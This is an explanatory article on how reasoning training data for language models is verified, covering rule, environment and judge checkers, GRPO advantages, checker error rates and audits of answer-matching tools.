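# How Reasoning Training Data for Language Models Is Checked: Rules, Environments and Judges

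## How checked examples train a language model

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers usually train it in two stages. Pre-training fits the network to a very large body of general text, and post-training is everything that follows. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "post-training" for instruction tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and other kinds of fine-tuning. A growing part of post-training aims at reasoning, which here means solving multi-step problems in mathematics, programming or science.

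An ordinary training example pairs a question with a good answer. Reasoning data usually also include a verdict, a signal of whether an attempt at the problem succeeded. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 150 studies and system reports, therefore treats each item as a record that links a task to a model's behaviour on it and to feedback on that behaviour. The verdict can come from a fixed program, the state of a software environment or a judge. The simplest case, a program that compares two numbers, is enough to show how a verdict changes a model.

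### One problem and its check

In *Lecture 5* of his course on post-training, Lambert shows what a reasoning model writes when asked for the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. The model being trained, which the literature calls the policy, goes through the numbers from 2 upwards and picks out 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. It adds them one at a time and puts its answer, 77, in a box. The working before the answer is the reasoning trace. The trace and answer together make one rollout, a complete attempt at the problem. On harder problems the trace can run to thousands of tokens.

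The checker is whatever turns the attempt into a verdict. Here it is a few lines of code that find the boxed answer, compare it with a stored reference (77) and return 1 or 0. The code ignores the trace, so a rollout that leaves out 2 and 7 but counts 9 as a prime also gets a 1, because its total is still 77.

The model has to put its answer where the checking program can find it. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) prompted the model to write its reasoning and its answer between separate pairs of markers. The company added a reward for following this format to the reward for a correct answer, and weighted the two equally.

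The policy picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, so eight attempts at the same problem can produce eight different rollouts. Suppose three give the correct answer, 77. Two count 1 as a prime and answer 78, one leaves out 2 and answers 75, one counts 9 as a prime and answers 86, and one stops at 17 and answers 58. The checker returns three 1s and five 0s.

### Filtering and reward

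A developer can do two things with those eight verdicts.

One is to filter. The developer keeps the three accepted rollouts, throws the other five away and trains the policy to reproduce the three, token by token. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, describe a standard version called RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), also known as rejection sampling, in three steps:

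1. Sample the same number of responses to every problem in a batch.
2. Keep only the responses with the highest reward, which normally means the correct ones.
3. Adjust the network to maximise the log-probability of what remains, then start again with the updated model.

Step 3 is ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the same procedure developers apply to solutions written by people. The verdict only determines what goes into the file, so the traces can come from a model other than the one being trained. Lambert points to OpenThoughts 3, a public set of 1.2 million examples with traces from QwQ-32B. OpenThinker3-7B reached strong reasoning performance by imitating such traces, without reinforcement learning.

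Filtering skews the training data towards easier problems. With eight attempts per problem, a problem that the policy nearly always solves contributes seven or eight accepted traces, and one that it rarely solves contributes one or none. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) raises this objection to sampling every prompt the same number of times.

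A verdict can also serve as a reward. All eight rollouts then take part in the update, which raises the probability of the accepted ones and lowers that of the rejected ones. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) notes that filtering reinforces every correct response equally and never penalises a wrong one, whereas a reward method can reinforce and penalise responses by varying amounts.

Lambert and colleagues named this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in November 2024, when they replaced the learned reward model of earlier methods with a verification function. DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025 and made the approach popular, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026).

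Rejected rollouts added less than one might expect in a comparison by Xiong and colleagues. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on problems from a pool of about 860,000 with reference answers, sampling four responses per problem, and averaged its accuracy over three benchmarks. The untrained model scored 23.6%, and plain filtering raised this to 52.3%. A refined version of filtering, which limits the size of each update and corrects for the samples coming from a slightly older copy of the model, reached 56.1%. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the reward method that DeepSeek-R1 used, also learns from the rejected rollouts and reached 56.3%. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, refined filtering scored 27.6% and GRPO 28.4%.

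Filtering also improved the models faster over the first 100 to 200 iterations, but GRPO later overtook it. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a policy trained only on its successes soon concentrates on a few ways of solving a problem and stops exploring others. The experiments used small models on mathematics problems, with responses of at most 4,096 tokens, so the near-tie may not carry over to larger runs.

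Developers often combine reward training with fine-tuning on filtered examples. DeepSeek-AI used only reward training for one model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. For DeepSeek-R1, it ran a round of reward training, used the resulting model to generate candidates, filtered them, fine-tuned on those that passed, and then ran reward training again. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the fine-tuning set held about 800,000 samples, some of them unrelated to reasoning.

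### What the stored data must contain

The checker is no longer needed once the traces that pass it have been saved to a file. A developer could delete the checker and give the file to someone else, who could still train a model to imitate the traces.

In reward training, the policy writes new rollouts at each step, so nobody can label them in advance. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's policy wrote 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions per step over 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts, and each had to be judged soon after it was written. A developer can instead store each problem with a means of judging any answer to it. Lambert and colleagues describe their RLVR data this way, as prompts with an accompanying binary verifier. About half of their 29,946 prompts are mathematics problems with a reference answer, which is enough to check a response without a worked solution. The rest are instructions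 with a constraint on the response, and a small function for each type of constraint tests whether the response meets it.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *VeriEvol*, produce both sorts of data from one pipeline, for mathematics problems that come with an image, and they store the two differently:

$$\text{imitation: } (I, q', r, \hat{a}, e) \qquad\qquad \text{reward: } (I, q', \hat{a}, v, m)$$

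Both records hold the image $I$, the question $q'$ and the answer $\hat{a}$. The imitation record also holds the reasoning trace $r$ and the supporting evidence $e$, because the model must learn to write the whole response. The reward record omits the trace because the policy must produce its own. It instead holds $v$, the verdict that supports the stored answer, and $m$, metadata that include the answer's standard form and the checker's specification. Verdicts on rollouts are separate from $v$ and come later, when training runs the checker that $m$ describes.

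Li and colleagues therefore set a stricter bar for reward data. A problem with a sound explanation can be useful for imitation even if no program can check a new answer to it. The reward set also requires a deterministic check, such as an exact match, a numeric tolerance or a test of symbolic equivalence. A wrong label does more damage in reward data because training uses it to score many rollouts. Li and colleagues also estimate how often a trained copy of the model solves each problem. They drop problems that it always or never solves, because GRPO gets no learning signal when every attempt at a problem earns the same reward.

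### The GRPO advantage, worked through

GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath*. The method it simplifies, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how well the policy ought to do. GRPO drops the second network and compares each rollout with the others on the same problem. For a group with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

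$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}}{\text{std}}$$

where mean and std are the average and the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

In the group of eight with three correct answers, the mean is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) = 0.484. Each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = +1.29. Each wrong one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 = −0.77. (This standard deviation divides by 8. Dividing by 7, the other common convention, would give +1.21 and −0.72.)

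The update then applies this advantage to every token of the rollout, whether the step it belongs to is correct or not. A positive advantage raises the probabilities of those tokens and a negative one lowers them, with a cap on how much a single update can gain from changing them. If a rollout adds the eight primes correctly to 77 and then adds 1 to get 78, the seven correct additions receive the same −0.77 as the mistake.

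When rewards are 0 or 1, the advantages depend only on the fraction $p$ of the group that the checker accepts. An accepted rollout gets $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a rejected one gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. For a group of eight:

| Accepted rollouts | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in group | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
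| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none in group |

Training pushes strongly towards a rare success and away from a rare failure. In the top and bottom rows, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so the version of the formula in Gupta and Joshi adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. All eight advantages are therefore zero, and the policy learns nothing about the problem from its eight rollouts. The only other term in DeepSeek-R1's objective is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, which contains no information about which answers were right.

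Such groups are common on hard problems. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, all eight attempts fail in about 66% of groups. With DeepSeek-R1's 16 rollouts, all fail in 44% of groups. DAPO, a variant of GRPO that *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses, keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect rollout. Lambert reports that developers also refill the batch with other problems when groups are dropped, and sample in advance to pick problems that the model solves roughly 20% to 80% of the time.

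Much of GRPO's success may come from the zeros it gives to groups in which every response fails. Xiong and colleagues compared it with Reinforce, an older method that in their setup gave every correct response +1 and every wrong one −1, without comparing responses within a group. When every response in a group is wrong, Reinforce makes all of them less likely, and the researchers found that training on such groups could significantly harm performance. Most of GRPO's gain over Reinforce came from zeroing out these groups. Dividing by the standard deviation made little difference.

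### When the checker is wrong

This arithmetic assumes the verdicts are correct. Suppose one of the three correct rollouts has "seventy-seven" in the box, and the checker, which compares strings of characters, returns 0. The group now has two accepted rollouts instead of three, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The two accepted rollouts get +1.73, and the other six get −0.58, including the correct one that the checker rejected.

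This is a false negative, meaning the checker rejects a correct attempt. The rollout should have received +1.29, but training now makes its reasoning less likely, with the same penalty per token as the rollout that stopped at 17 and answered 58. The error also makes training reinforce the two accepted rollouts too strongly and penalize the five wrong ones too lightly.

A false positive is a wrong attempt that the checker accepts. For example, a checker that searches the whole response for "77" would accept the rollout that reached 77 and then added 1, although its answer is 78. Four of the eight rollouts would then be accepted, so the mean and standard deviation of the rewards would both be 0.5. The wrong rollout's normalized reward would rise from −0.77 to +1.00, the same as that of the three correct rollouts.

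Gupta and Joshi define a rate for each type of error. The false-positive rate is the share of incorrect responses that the checker accepts, one in five in this example. The false-negative rate is the share of correct responses that it rejects, one in three in the earlier example. Both rates depend on what the designer meant to reward. The rollout that took 9 for a prime and still reached 77 is a true success if the aim is a correct final answer, but a false positive if the aim is valid reasoning.

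The harm from a checking error also depends on how the verdict is used. Under filtering, a false negative discards one usable trace, and the policy never trains on it. Under GRPO, the policy does train on the rejected trace and becomes less likely to produce it. A false positive does harm in both cases, because even filtering adds the wrong trace to the training data as an example to imitate.

A single checking mistake matters most on hard problems. If all eight rollouts are wrong and the checker accepts one, that rollout receives an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight, when the group should have contributed nothing. If exactly one rollout is right and the checker rejects it, all the advantages are zero and the only correct rollout contributes nothing to training. Gupta and Joshi write that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, but the effect over a whole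 training run depends on the kind of error.

The reference answer can also be wrong. If someone had stored 78 as the answer to the prime problem, even an accurate comparison would reject the three correct rollouts and accept the two that counted 1 as a prime. The same errors would recur each time the problem came up.

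## Sorting reasoning data by how it is checked

A few lines of code can check the answer to the prime problem because it is a single number. Other tasks about primes need other checks. A proof assistant such as Lean can verify a formal proof of a theorem about primes, but a proof in ordinary English needs a reader. If a model has to repair a program that adds up primes, someone has to inspect the program.

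Dataset names usually give only the domain, such as mathematics or code. In their primer on post-training reasoning data, Li and colleagues argue that the domain is a poor guide to what a model can learn from an example, because the learning signal depends on what a developer can check. They therefore sort the data by "verification contract", their term for the kind of check, which can be programmatic, environmental or judgment-required.

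### Rules, environments and judges

In a programmatic or rule-based check, a fixed program compares an answer with a reference, runs code against tests or verifies a proof. The result can be used to train a model on its finished answer, code or proof, but the check covers nothing else, such as the reasoning behind a correct total. Li and colleagues see this as the main weakness. A rising pass rate may also mean only that the policy more often produces outputs it could already produce before training.

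An environmental check applies when the policy acts inside software, such as a website, an operating system or a code repository. The verdict depends on the state that the policy's actions leave behind. If the task is to cancel an order, the check uses the order's status in the database, not the model's claim to have cancelled it. Developers can therefore train on whole sequences of actions, including responses to error messages. The typical failure occurs when developers save the data, because they often cut failed actions and retries from successful transcripts. Those steps are the best evidence of which action made the difference, and Li and colleagues therefore want developers to release episodes that others can replay.

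Judgment-required checks cover medical advice, factual accuracy, safety and other matters that no program can settle. A person or a language model applies written criteria, called a rubric, and the data should include the rubric, the evidence and the judge's verdict. If a developer hides the judge's identity, prompt or rubric, outsiders cannot tell whether a trained model gives better medical advice or has only learned one judge's preferences.

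Gupta and Joshi conclude from 58 studies that whether a checker errs by accepting wrong answers or by rejecting correct ones depends on what it tests and who built it, so a developer cannot predict this from the kind of check. Unit tests, for example, mostly err by accepting wrong programs. Yet when language models wrote additional tests to repair weak test suites, 61.9% of those tests were defective and rejected even the reference solution.

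### An example as a record

A prompt and a response do not show what produced the verdict, or whether there was one. The record that Li and colleagues use instead has four parts:

- the problem, or the state in which the model starts;
- the model's behaviour, such as a reasoning trace or a series of actions;
- the feedback on that behaviour;
- the provenance, meaning which sources, models and filters produced the item.

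They argue that a researcher needs all four parts to work out why a model improved. Two datasets with the same prompts can train different behaviour if one rewards the final number and the other rewards sound steps.

*DeepMath-103K* (He, Liang and colleagues, 2025) provides records of this sort for about 103,000 mathematics problems. Each record has a question, a final answer, a difficulty score, a topic and three solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. In one record, the question is to compute a line integral around an ellipse, and the stored answer is 2π.

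The researchers used these records to train Qwen2.5-7B in different ways. Before this training, the model solved 54.8% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Imitating one stored solution per problem raised this to 69.2%, and imitating all three raised it to 74.1%. Reward training against the stored answers raised it to 85.5%. Reward training also sampled 16 attempts per question over 500 steps and very probably used far more computation, so the comparison does not isolate the value of the verdicts. Even so, the results show that a reader who knows only that a model was trained on 103,000 mathematics problems knows little about what it learned from them.

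The source of a model's training data can affect whether its test scores are valid. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) introduced PRM800K, a set of human verdicts on individual reasoning steps. PRM800K's training data include 4,500 problems from the test set of MATH, a standard benchmark, so the researchers tested their models only on the remaining 500. A developer who used PRM800K without knowing this could test a model on problems it was trained on.

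### Where the feedback enters

Li and colleagues also ask which part of an attempt the feedback addresses: the final answer, a reasoning step, a single action or the whole episode. One small repair job can produce records of all four types.

Suppose a program should print the sum of all primes below *n*. For *n* = 20 it prints 78 instead of 77, because its loop starts at 1 and counts 1 as a prime. A user asks a model to fix the program and report the correct total. One rollout goes like this:

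1. The model reasons that the total is one too high, so subtracting 1 from the result will fix the program.
2. It makes that edit.
3. It runs the program. For *n* = 20 the output is 77, but for *n* = 1 it is −1, although there are no primes below 1 and the sum should be 0.
4. The model reasons that the loop must be counting 1 as a prime.
5. It removes the subtraction and starts the loop at 2. The program now prints 77 and 0.
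6. It reports a total of 77.

| Feedback on | Context in the record | Behaviour under judgment | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | The request and the reference, 77 | The reported total, 77 | Correct |
| Reasoning step | The request, the program and any earlier reasoning | The inference that subtracting 1 will fix the program | Incorrect |
| Single action | The program before and after the edit | The edit that subtracts 1 | Incorrect, since the program prints −1 for *n* = 1 |
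| Whole episode | The original program, every action and its result, and the final program | All the actions together | Success, since the final program prints 77 and 0 |

These four records would train different behaviour. The final-answer record would give the same verdict to a model that worked out the total itself without opening the program. The step and action records penalize the bad idea even though the attempt ended well. The episode record rewards the whole attempt, so under GRPO the tokens of the mistaken edit receive the same positive advantage as those of the repair. But only the episode record preserves the recovery, in which a second test exposed the mistake and led to the right fix.

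The kind of check and the entry point are independent choices, because people, models and programs can all judge a single step. In *ToolComp* (2025), a dataset of tasks that require several software tools, human annotators marked the thought, the action and the action's input in each step as correct or incorrect. When a step was wrong, the annotator rewrote it before the model continued. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces such labels with a program that checks each operation against its declared input and output types, so no one has to label steps or train a model to judge them. But a check of types alone would pass the edit that subtracts 1, because the program still returns a whole number.

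A judge can also be reliable on one kind of step and unreliable on another. *PRO-Step* (2026) uses step labels from the language model QwQ-32B to train models that search for documents before answering a question. The paper compares these labels with a frontier model's and measures agreement with κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. κ was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the judge had to decide whether a thought added useful new information. The lowest figure rests on few cases, because reasoning steps made up only 10% of that audit. In a separate audit of 50 attempts, the research team's own labels matched QwQ-32B's on 84% of steps overall, though agreement could again have varied by kind of step.

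### Other ways to sort the same checks

Gupta and Joshi study wrong verdicts, so they group checkers by what each compares a response with. Answer checkers compare it with a reference answer. Execution-based checkers, which include both unit tests and Lean, run the response. Model-based verifiers are language models that judge a response against a reference. Another group covers rewards that lack a trusted reference or a checker.

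Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, begin with how a developer obtains the reward, distinguishing handwritten rules, reward models that learn to predict a score, and self-reward, where the policy supplies its own feedback. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) sorts benchmarks by type of verification and by asymmetry, meaning how much easier a solution is to check than to find.

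Applied to five common checks, the definitions in three of these surveys give the following groups:

| Check | Li and colleagues | Gupta and Joshi | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program compares a number with a stored answer | Programmatic | Answer checker | Rule-based |
| Lean verifies a proof | Programmatic | Execution-based | Rule-based |
| Tests run on a repository after an agent has edited it | Environmental | Execution-based | Rule-based |
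| A language model scores a response against a rubric | Judgment-required | Reference or checker missing | Model-based |
| The policy's own majority vote serves as the answer | No class of its own | Reference or checker missing | Self-reward |

Whether repository tests belong with tests of a single function depends on what the classification is for. Someone counting wrong verdicts can group them, since a weak test accepts bad code in both cases. But the two differ for someone building a dataset, because a single-function task needs a prompt and some tests, while a repository task also needs a working copy of the repository and a way to reset it after each attempt.

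Pan and colleagues treat the choice between outcome and step feedback as a property of learned reward models, which leaves no obvious place for a program that checks steps. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by classifying the type of check separately from whether it applies to outcomes or steps. Their scheme is weaker on majority voting, which they discuss as a way of building data but do not assign to any of their three kinds of check.

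### Six datasets

A dataset's name can be a poor guide to how its data was checked. For example, *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) describes several releases of the public collection of reasoning traces of the same name. For the version with 114,000 questions, the developers used answer matching and unit tests to remove traces with wrong answers. OpenThoughts2-1M mixes 600,000 verified samples with 200,000 unverified ones from other sources. The 1.2-million-example version, which was used to train OpenThinker3-7B, has no answer filter.

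Guha and colleagues dropped the filter after testing it. They generated 63,200 answers to mathematics questions, applied one filtering method at a time and trained a model on 31,600 of the answers that remained. Models trained on a random selection averaged 41.6% over eight benchmarks, while those trained on answers that a GPT model had verified averaged 40.0%. Filters for code and science also did not clearly improve on using all the answers. These experiments covered only imitation of traces from a strong teacher model, not reward training.

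The table below puts Lean, SWE-Gym (software engineering tasks for agents) and HealthBench (an evaluation of answers to health questions) in the same categories as Li and colleagues do.

| Dataset | Kind of check | Where feedback enters | What produces the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMath-103K | Rule | Final answer | A program compares the answer with the stored one and returns +1 or −1 |
| PRM800K | Judge | Reasoning step | People gave 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems |
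| Lean proof corpus | Rule | Whole proof or single proof step | The proof assistant accepts or rejects it |
| SWE-Gym | Environment | Whole episode | Tests run on the repository that the agent leaves behind |
| HealthBench | Judge | Final answer | A judge applies a rubric |
| OpenThoughts | Rule, mixed or none, depending on the release | Final answer, where there is a check | Answer matching and unit tests in the 114,000-question version |

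Even the simplest entry, DeepMath-103K, depends partly on a model. It checks answers with a rule, but it includes a problem only if three DeepSeek-R1 solutions gave the same final answer and that answer matched the original source's, where the source had one. If all three solutions reached the same wrong answer and the source had none, the wrong answer would become the reference.

### Cases on the border

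Lean is both a rule and an environment. When a model writes a line of a proof, Lean either rejects it or returns a new proof state that shows what remains to be proved. Li and colleagues note that action and verification are the same event here, because a valid move is one that passes the check. Judgment can still be involved earlier, when a person or a model translates the original problem into Lean's formal language. Gupta and Joshi point out that Lean certifies a proof of the formal statement but cannot check whether that statement captures the intended problem.

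A language model that only decides whether two answers match is harder to classify, but it is safer to treat it as a judge than as a rule. A program can often do the same task, but the language model's errors are more like a judge's. On MATH-500, according to Gupta and Joshi, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, whereas a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. A developer who grouped the two because both compare answers would overlook most of the language model's risk.

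Many agent tasks need more than one check. In the repair job above, tests can show whether the program prints the right totals, but a reviewer may also have to judge whether the new code is readable. Li and colleagues allow for this by listing unit tests, the state of the environment and a judge among the things that can define success in an agent task. Classifying each verdict separately is clearer than giving such a dataset a single label. If the developer adds the verdicts into one reward, the record should keep the separate scores so that others can tell whether a higher reward came from working code or from a more favourable reviewer.

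Li and colleagues describe their primer as a question-driven synthesis rather than a formal meta-analysis. It relies on public work, so it excludes companies' undisclosed data and methods. They did not re-run any training, audit datasets for leaked test problems or validate every checker, and they do not offer a causal ranking of methods. It is therefore still an open question whether the kind of check predicts training results better than the domain does. An experiment could answer part of this question by keeping the problems, model and training method fixed and changing only the check.

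## Comparing a final answer with a reference

Many answers have several common correct forms, unlike the 77 in the prime problem. If the stored reference is 1/2 and the policy answers 0.5, the checker has to determine that the two are equal.

### From response to verdict

*xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) splits the check into extraction, which picks the final answer out of the response, and an equivalence test, which puts that answer and the reference into a standard form and compares them. An error in extraction, standardization or comparison can cause a correct answer, such as 0.5, to be marked wrong.

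A checker usually extracts the answer by matching a text pattern, such as the contents of the last box. If the policy writes "so the probability is 0.5" without a box, a checker that looks for one finds nothing and returns 0. A looser pattern could take the last number in the response, but it would pick the wrong number whenever the policy went on to check its work. The choice of extraction method alone can shift a model's score on MATH by up to 10 points, according to Gupta and Joshi.

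Normalisation then removes differences that do not matter. Models usually write mathematics in LaTeX, a typesetting language, so a normaliser might delete spaces and dollar signs and rewrite both `1/2` and `\dfrac{1}{2}` as `\frac{1}{2}`. These edits do not turn 0.5 into a fraction, so the programmer has to add a separate rule for decimals.

There are three common ways to compare the answers. String comparison requires identical characters. Numeric comparison evaluates both answers and allows a small difference, often relative to the size of the reference. Symbolic comparison uses a computer algebra system such as SymPy to subtract one answer from the other and test whether the result simplifies to zero. The table assumes a relative tolerance of 0.0001 and no special rules.

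| Reference | Response | String | Numeric | Symbolic | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.5 | Reject | Accept | Accept | Yes |
| 1/3 | 0.33333 | Reject | Accept | Reject | Only if the question allows rounding |
| 10,000 | 10,001 | Reject | Accept | Reject | No |
| π/4 | 45° | Reject | Reject | Reject | Yes, for an angle |

The numeric and symbolic methods can match 0.5 with `\frac{1}{2}` only if the program can parse both. A converter that expects plain decimals fails on `\frac{1}{2}` and returns no result, which the training code may record as a 0. Simple string comparison also fails on unreduced fractions. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a checker marks 12/36 wrong against 1/3.

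The last pair in the table comes from Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. Whether 45° is right depends on the question, which many rule-based checkers do not use.

Some checkers run the three comparisons in order and accept the answer as soon as one succeeds. Such a checker accepts correct answers that the string test alone would reject, but it also accepts any wrong answer that passes at least one of the tests.

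### Xin's audit of four checkers

Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, reported that a standard evaluation program accepted only about 94% of its own reference answers, and attributed the rejections to LaTeX parsing. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) investigates which forms of answer cause such failures.

Xin started from 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic, and applied rewrites that preserve the meaning by construction, such as adding a full stop or turning a fraction into a decimal. If a checker rejected one of these, that was a false negative, and nobody had to judge the case by hand. Other rewrites changed the meaning, for example by adding 1 to the answer, so any acceptance was a false positive. The audit used 43 kinds of rewrite and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers.

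Two of the checkers were configurations of one library, Hugging Face's Math-Verify. One looks for LaTeX, which is the default, and the other for plain expressions. The third was a string normaliser descended from DeepSeekMath's, and the fourth was a cascade of string, numeric and symbolic comparison. Xin scored each checker only on the forms it claims to handle:

| Checker | Equivalent rewrites scored | Accepted |
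|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 28,570 | 95.2% |
| Cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 31,266 | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 22,953 | 53.8% |

Xin describes this as a 41.3-point spread on identical inputs, but the counts show that the inputs differ. For example, unreduced fractions and sets are outside the string normaliser's stated scope, and it rejected all 2,696 of them. When every checker is scored on all 31,266 rewrites, the scores calculated from Xin's tables fall to about 87% for the string normaliser and about 42% for the plain-expression configuration. The choice of checker therefore matters at least as much as the 41.3-point spread suggests, but the string normaliser no longer scores highest. Without the synthetic answers, Xin's scores range from 57.5% to 88.3%.

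The two Math-Verify configurations disagreed on 49.9% of pairs. The comparison covers all 31,266 rewrites, including 8,313 in forms that the plain-expression configuration is not meant to read, which accounts for part of the disagreement. A developer can easily use a configuration on answers it was not meant for, and readers of the results would rarely know, because publications seldom state the configuration.

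Trivial differences in whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the LaTeX configuration's failures and 74.1% of the plain-expression configuration's. Both accept `\frac{1}{2}` but reject the same fraction followed by a full stop. These shares depend partly on the test, since about half of the rewrites changed only whitespace or punctuation. But the LaTeX configuration rejected 37.2% of those rewrites while accepting every unreduced fraction, so the mix of rewrites doesn't fully explain the result. A few lines of clean-up code could remove much of this weakness.

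Rewriting a fraction as a decimal, such as 1/2 as 0.5, caused fewer failures overall, but the string normaliser still rejected 25.4% of these rewrites and the plain-expression configuration rejected 19.1%.

The cascade crashed or gave no verdict on 12.7% of the equivalent rewrites and accepted all the others. It also accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, and none when the reference was smaller. Its relative tolerance of 0.0001 allows an error of 1 at 10,000 and an error of 100 at a million. This predictably produces false positives on questions that ask for an exact count.

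### Errors on answers that models write

Xin's rewrites show what a checker can get wrong, but models do not produce all of those forms equally often. Huang and colleagues tested three rule-based checkers on language models' responses to problems from four mathematics datasets. They treated GPT-4o's verdicts as correct, and these agreed closely with the verdicts of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000 responses (κ = 0.93).

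Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. It was at least 99% for every checker on every mathematics dataset. Recall is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, so it equals 1 minus the false-negative rate. It varied much more, as these results for answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B show:

| Checker | Math | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
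|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

VERL's checker, which mainly matches strings, did worst. On the general-science set, which includes physics and finance, precision stayed at 98% or higher, but two of the three checkers rejected more than half of the correct answers. Recall also fell as the models answering the questions became stronger. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to complex problems that only strong models solve, because the rules fail to match the correct answers to those problems.

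Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, examined rejections on a larger scale. They had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times. A rule-based checker, Prime Verifier, rejected about 226,000 responses that had an answer in a box. Two larger language models then reviewed the rejected responses, and both judged 87,000 of them, or 38.5%, correct. A manual review of 200 of these found one mistake.

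The 38% in *TinyV* is a share of the rejected responses, although the abstract presents it as a share of all responses. If the checker accepted most of the roughly 750,000 others, its false-negative rate was closer to 10%, which fits the recall that Huang and colleagues found.

The most common cause was words in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and then differences in notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other. Removing stray full stops would therefore help less with real responses than one might expect from Xin's audit.

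Xu and colleagues also measured the errors during GRPO training on 5,000 hard problems. Early in training, Prime Verifier found no correct rollout for 50% of the problems, while the language models found none for 35%. On the 15% of problems that account for the difference, the policy had produced a correct solution at least once in eight attempts but received only zero rewards, so it learned nothing from those attempts.

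Developers can avoid such errors by training only on problems with simple answers, but the model then gets less practice on other kinds of problem. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of 5,000 problems, using Prime Verifier for both. The model scored 53.0% on a benchmark of hard-to-check answers after training on easily checked problems, and 58.6% after training on problems prone to false negatives.

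### Reviewing only the rejections

A language model that sees the question, the reference and the response can recognise that 45° matches π/4. Unlike the rubric judges covered in a later section, it only decides whether two answers agree. A rule accepts an answer only when its code finds a match, so it usually gives a 0 to a correct answer in an unfamiliar form. A language model tends to make the opposite error, because it always produces some judgment and can accept an odd or meaningless answer. The MATH-500 comparison above fits this pattern, since only the language model accepted wrong answers.

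Judging every rollout with a large model is also expensive. Chen and colleagues paid $13.09 for GPT-4o to judge their test set of about 6,100 responses. At that price, judging DeepSeek-R1-Zero's roughly 5.3 million rollouts would cost about $11,000.

A hybrid checker limits both the cost and the extra errors. The rule judges every response, and a small language model reviews only those that the rule rejects. If $f_r$ and $n_r$ are the rule's false-positive and false-negative rates, and $f_m$ and $n_m$ are the small model's rates on the responses it reviews, the combined rates are

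$$f = f_r + (1 - f_r)\,f_m \qquad\qquad n = n_r\,n_m$$

A hybrid can reject fewer correct answers than its rule does alone. If the rule rejects 10% of correct answers and the model recovers half of them, the second formula gives a rejection rate of 5%. But by the first formula, a hybrid can never accept fewer wrong answers than its rule. Since $f_r$ is usually close to zero, $f$ is roughly $f_m$. If $f_m$ is 5% and errors are independent, the hybrid has a 34% chance of accepting at least one answer from a group of eight wrong rollouts, and a lone false positive receives the full advantage of +2.65.

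Huang and colleagues paired Math-Verify with a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that had not been specially trained as a checker. On DeepScaleR, recall rose from 93.5% to 96.8%, while the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 0.5% to 1.4%. The tradeoff was worse on Skywork-OR1, where recall rose from 87.7% to 90.3% and the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 1.2% to 4.6%.

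This hybrid still worked better as a reward than the rule alone. Qwen2.5-7B, trained on DeepScaleR, averaged 57.3% over six mathematics benchmarks with the hybrid and 55.0% with Math-Verify, but training with the hybrid took 25.7% longer.

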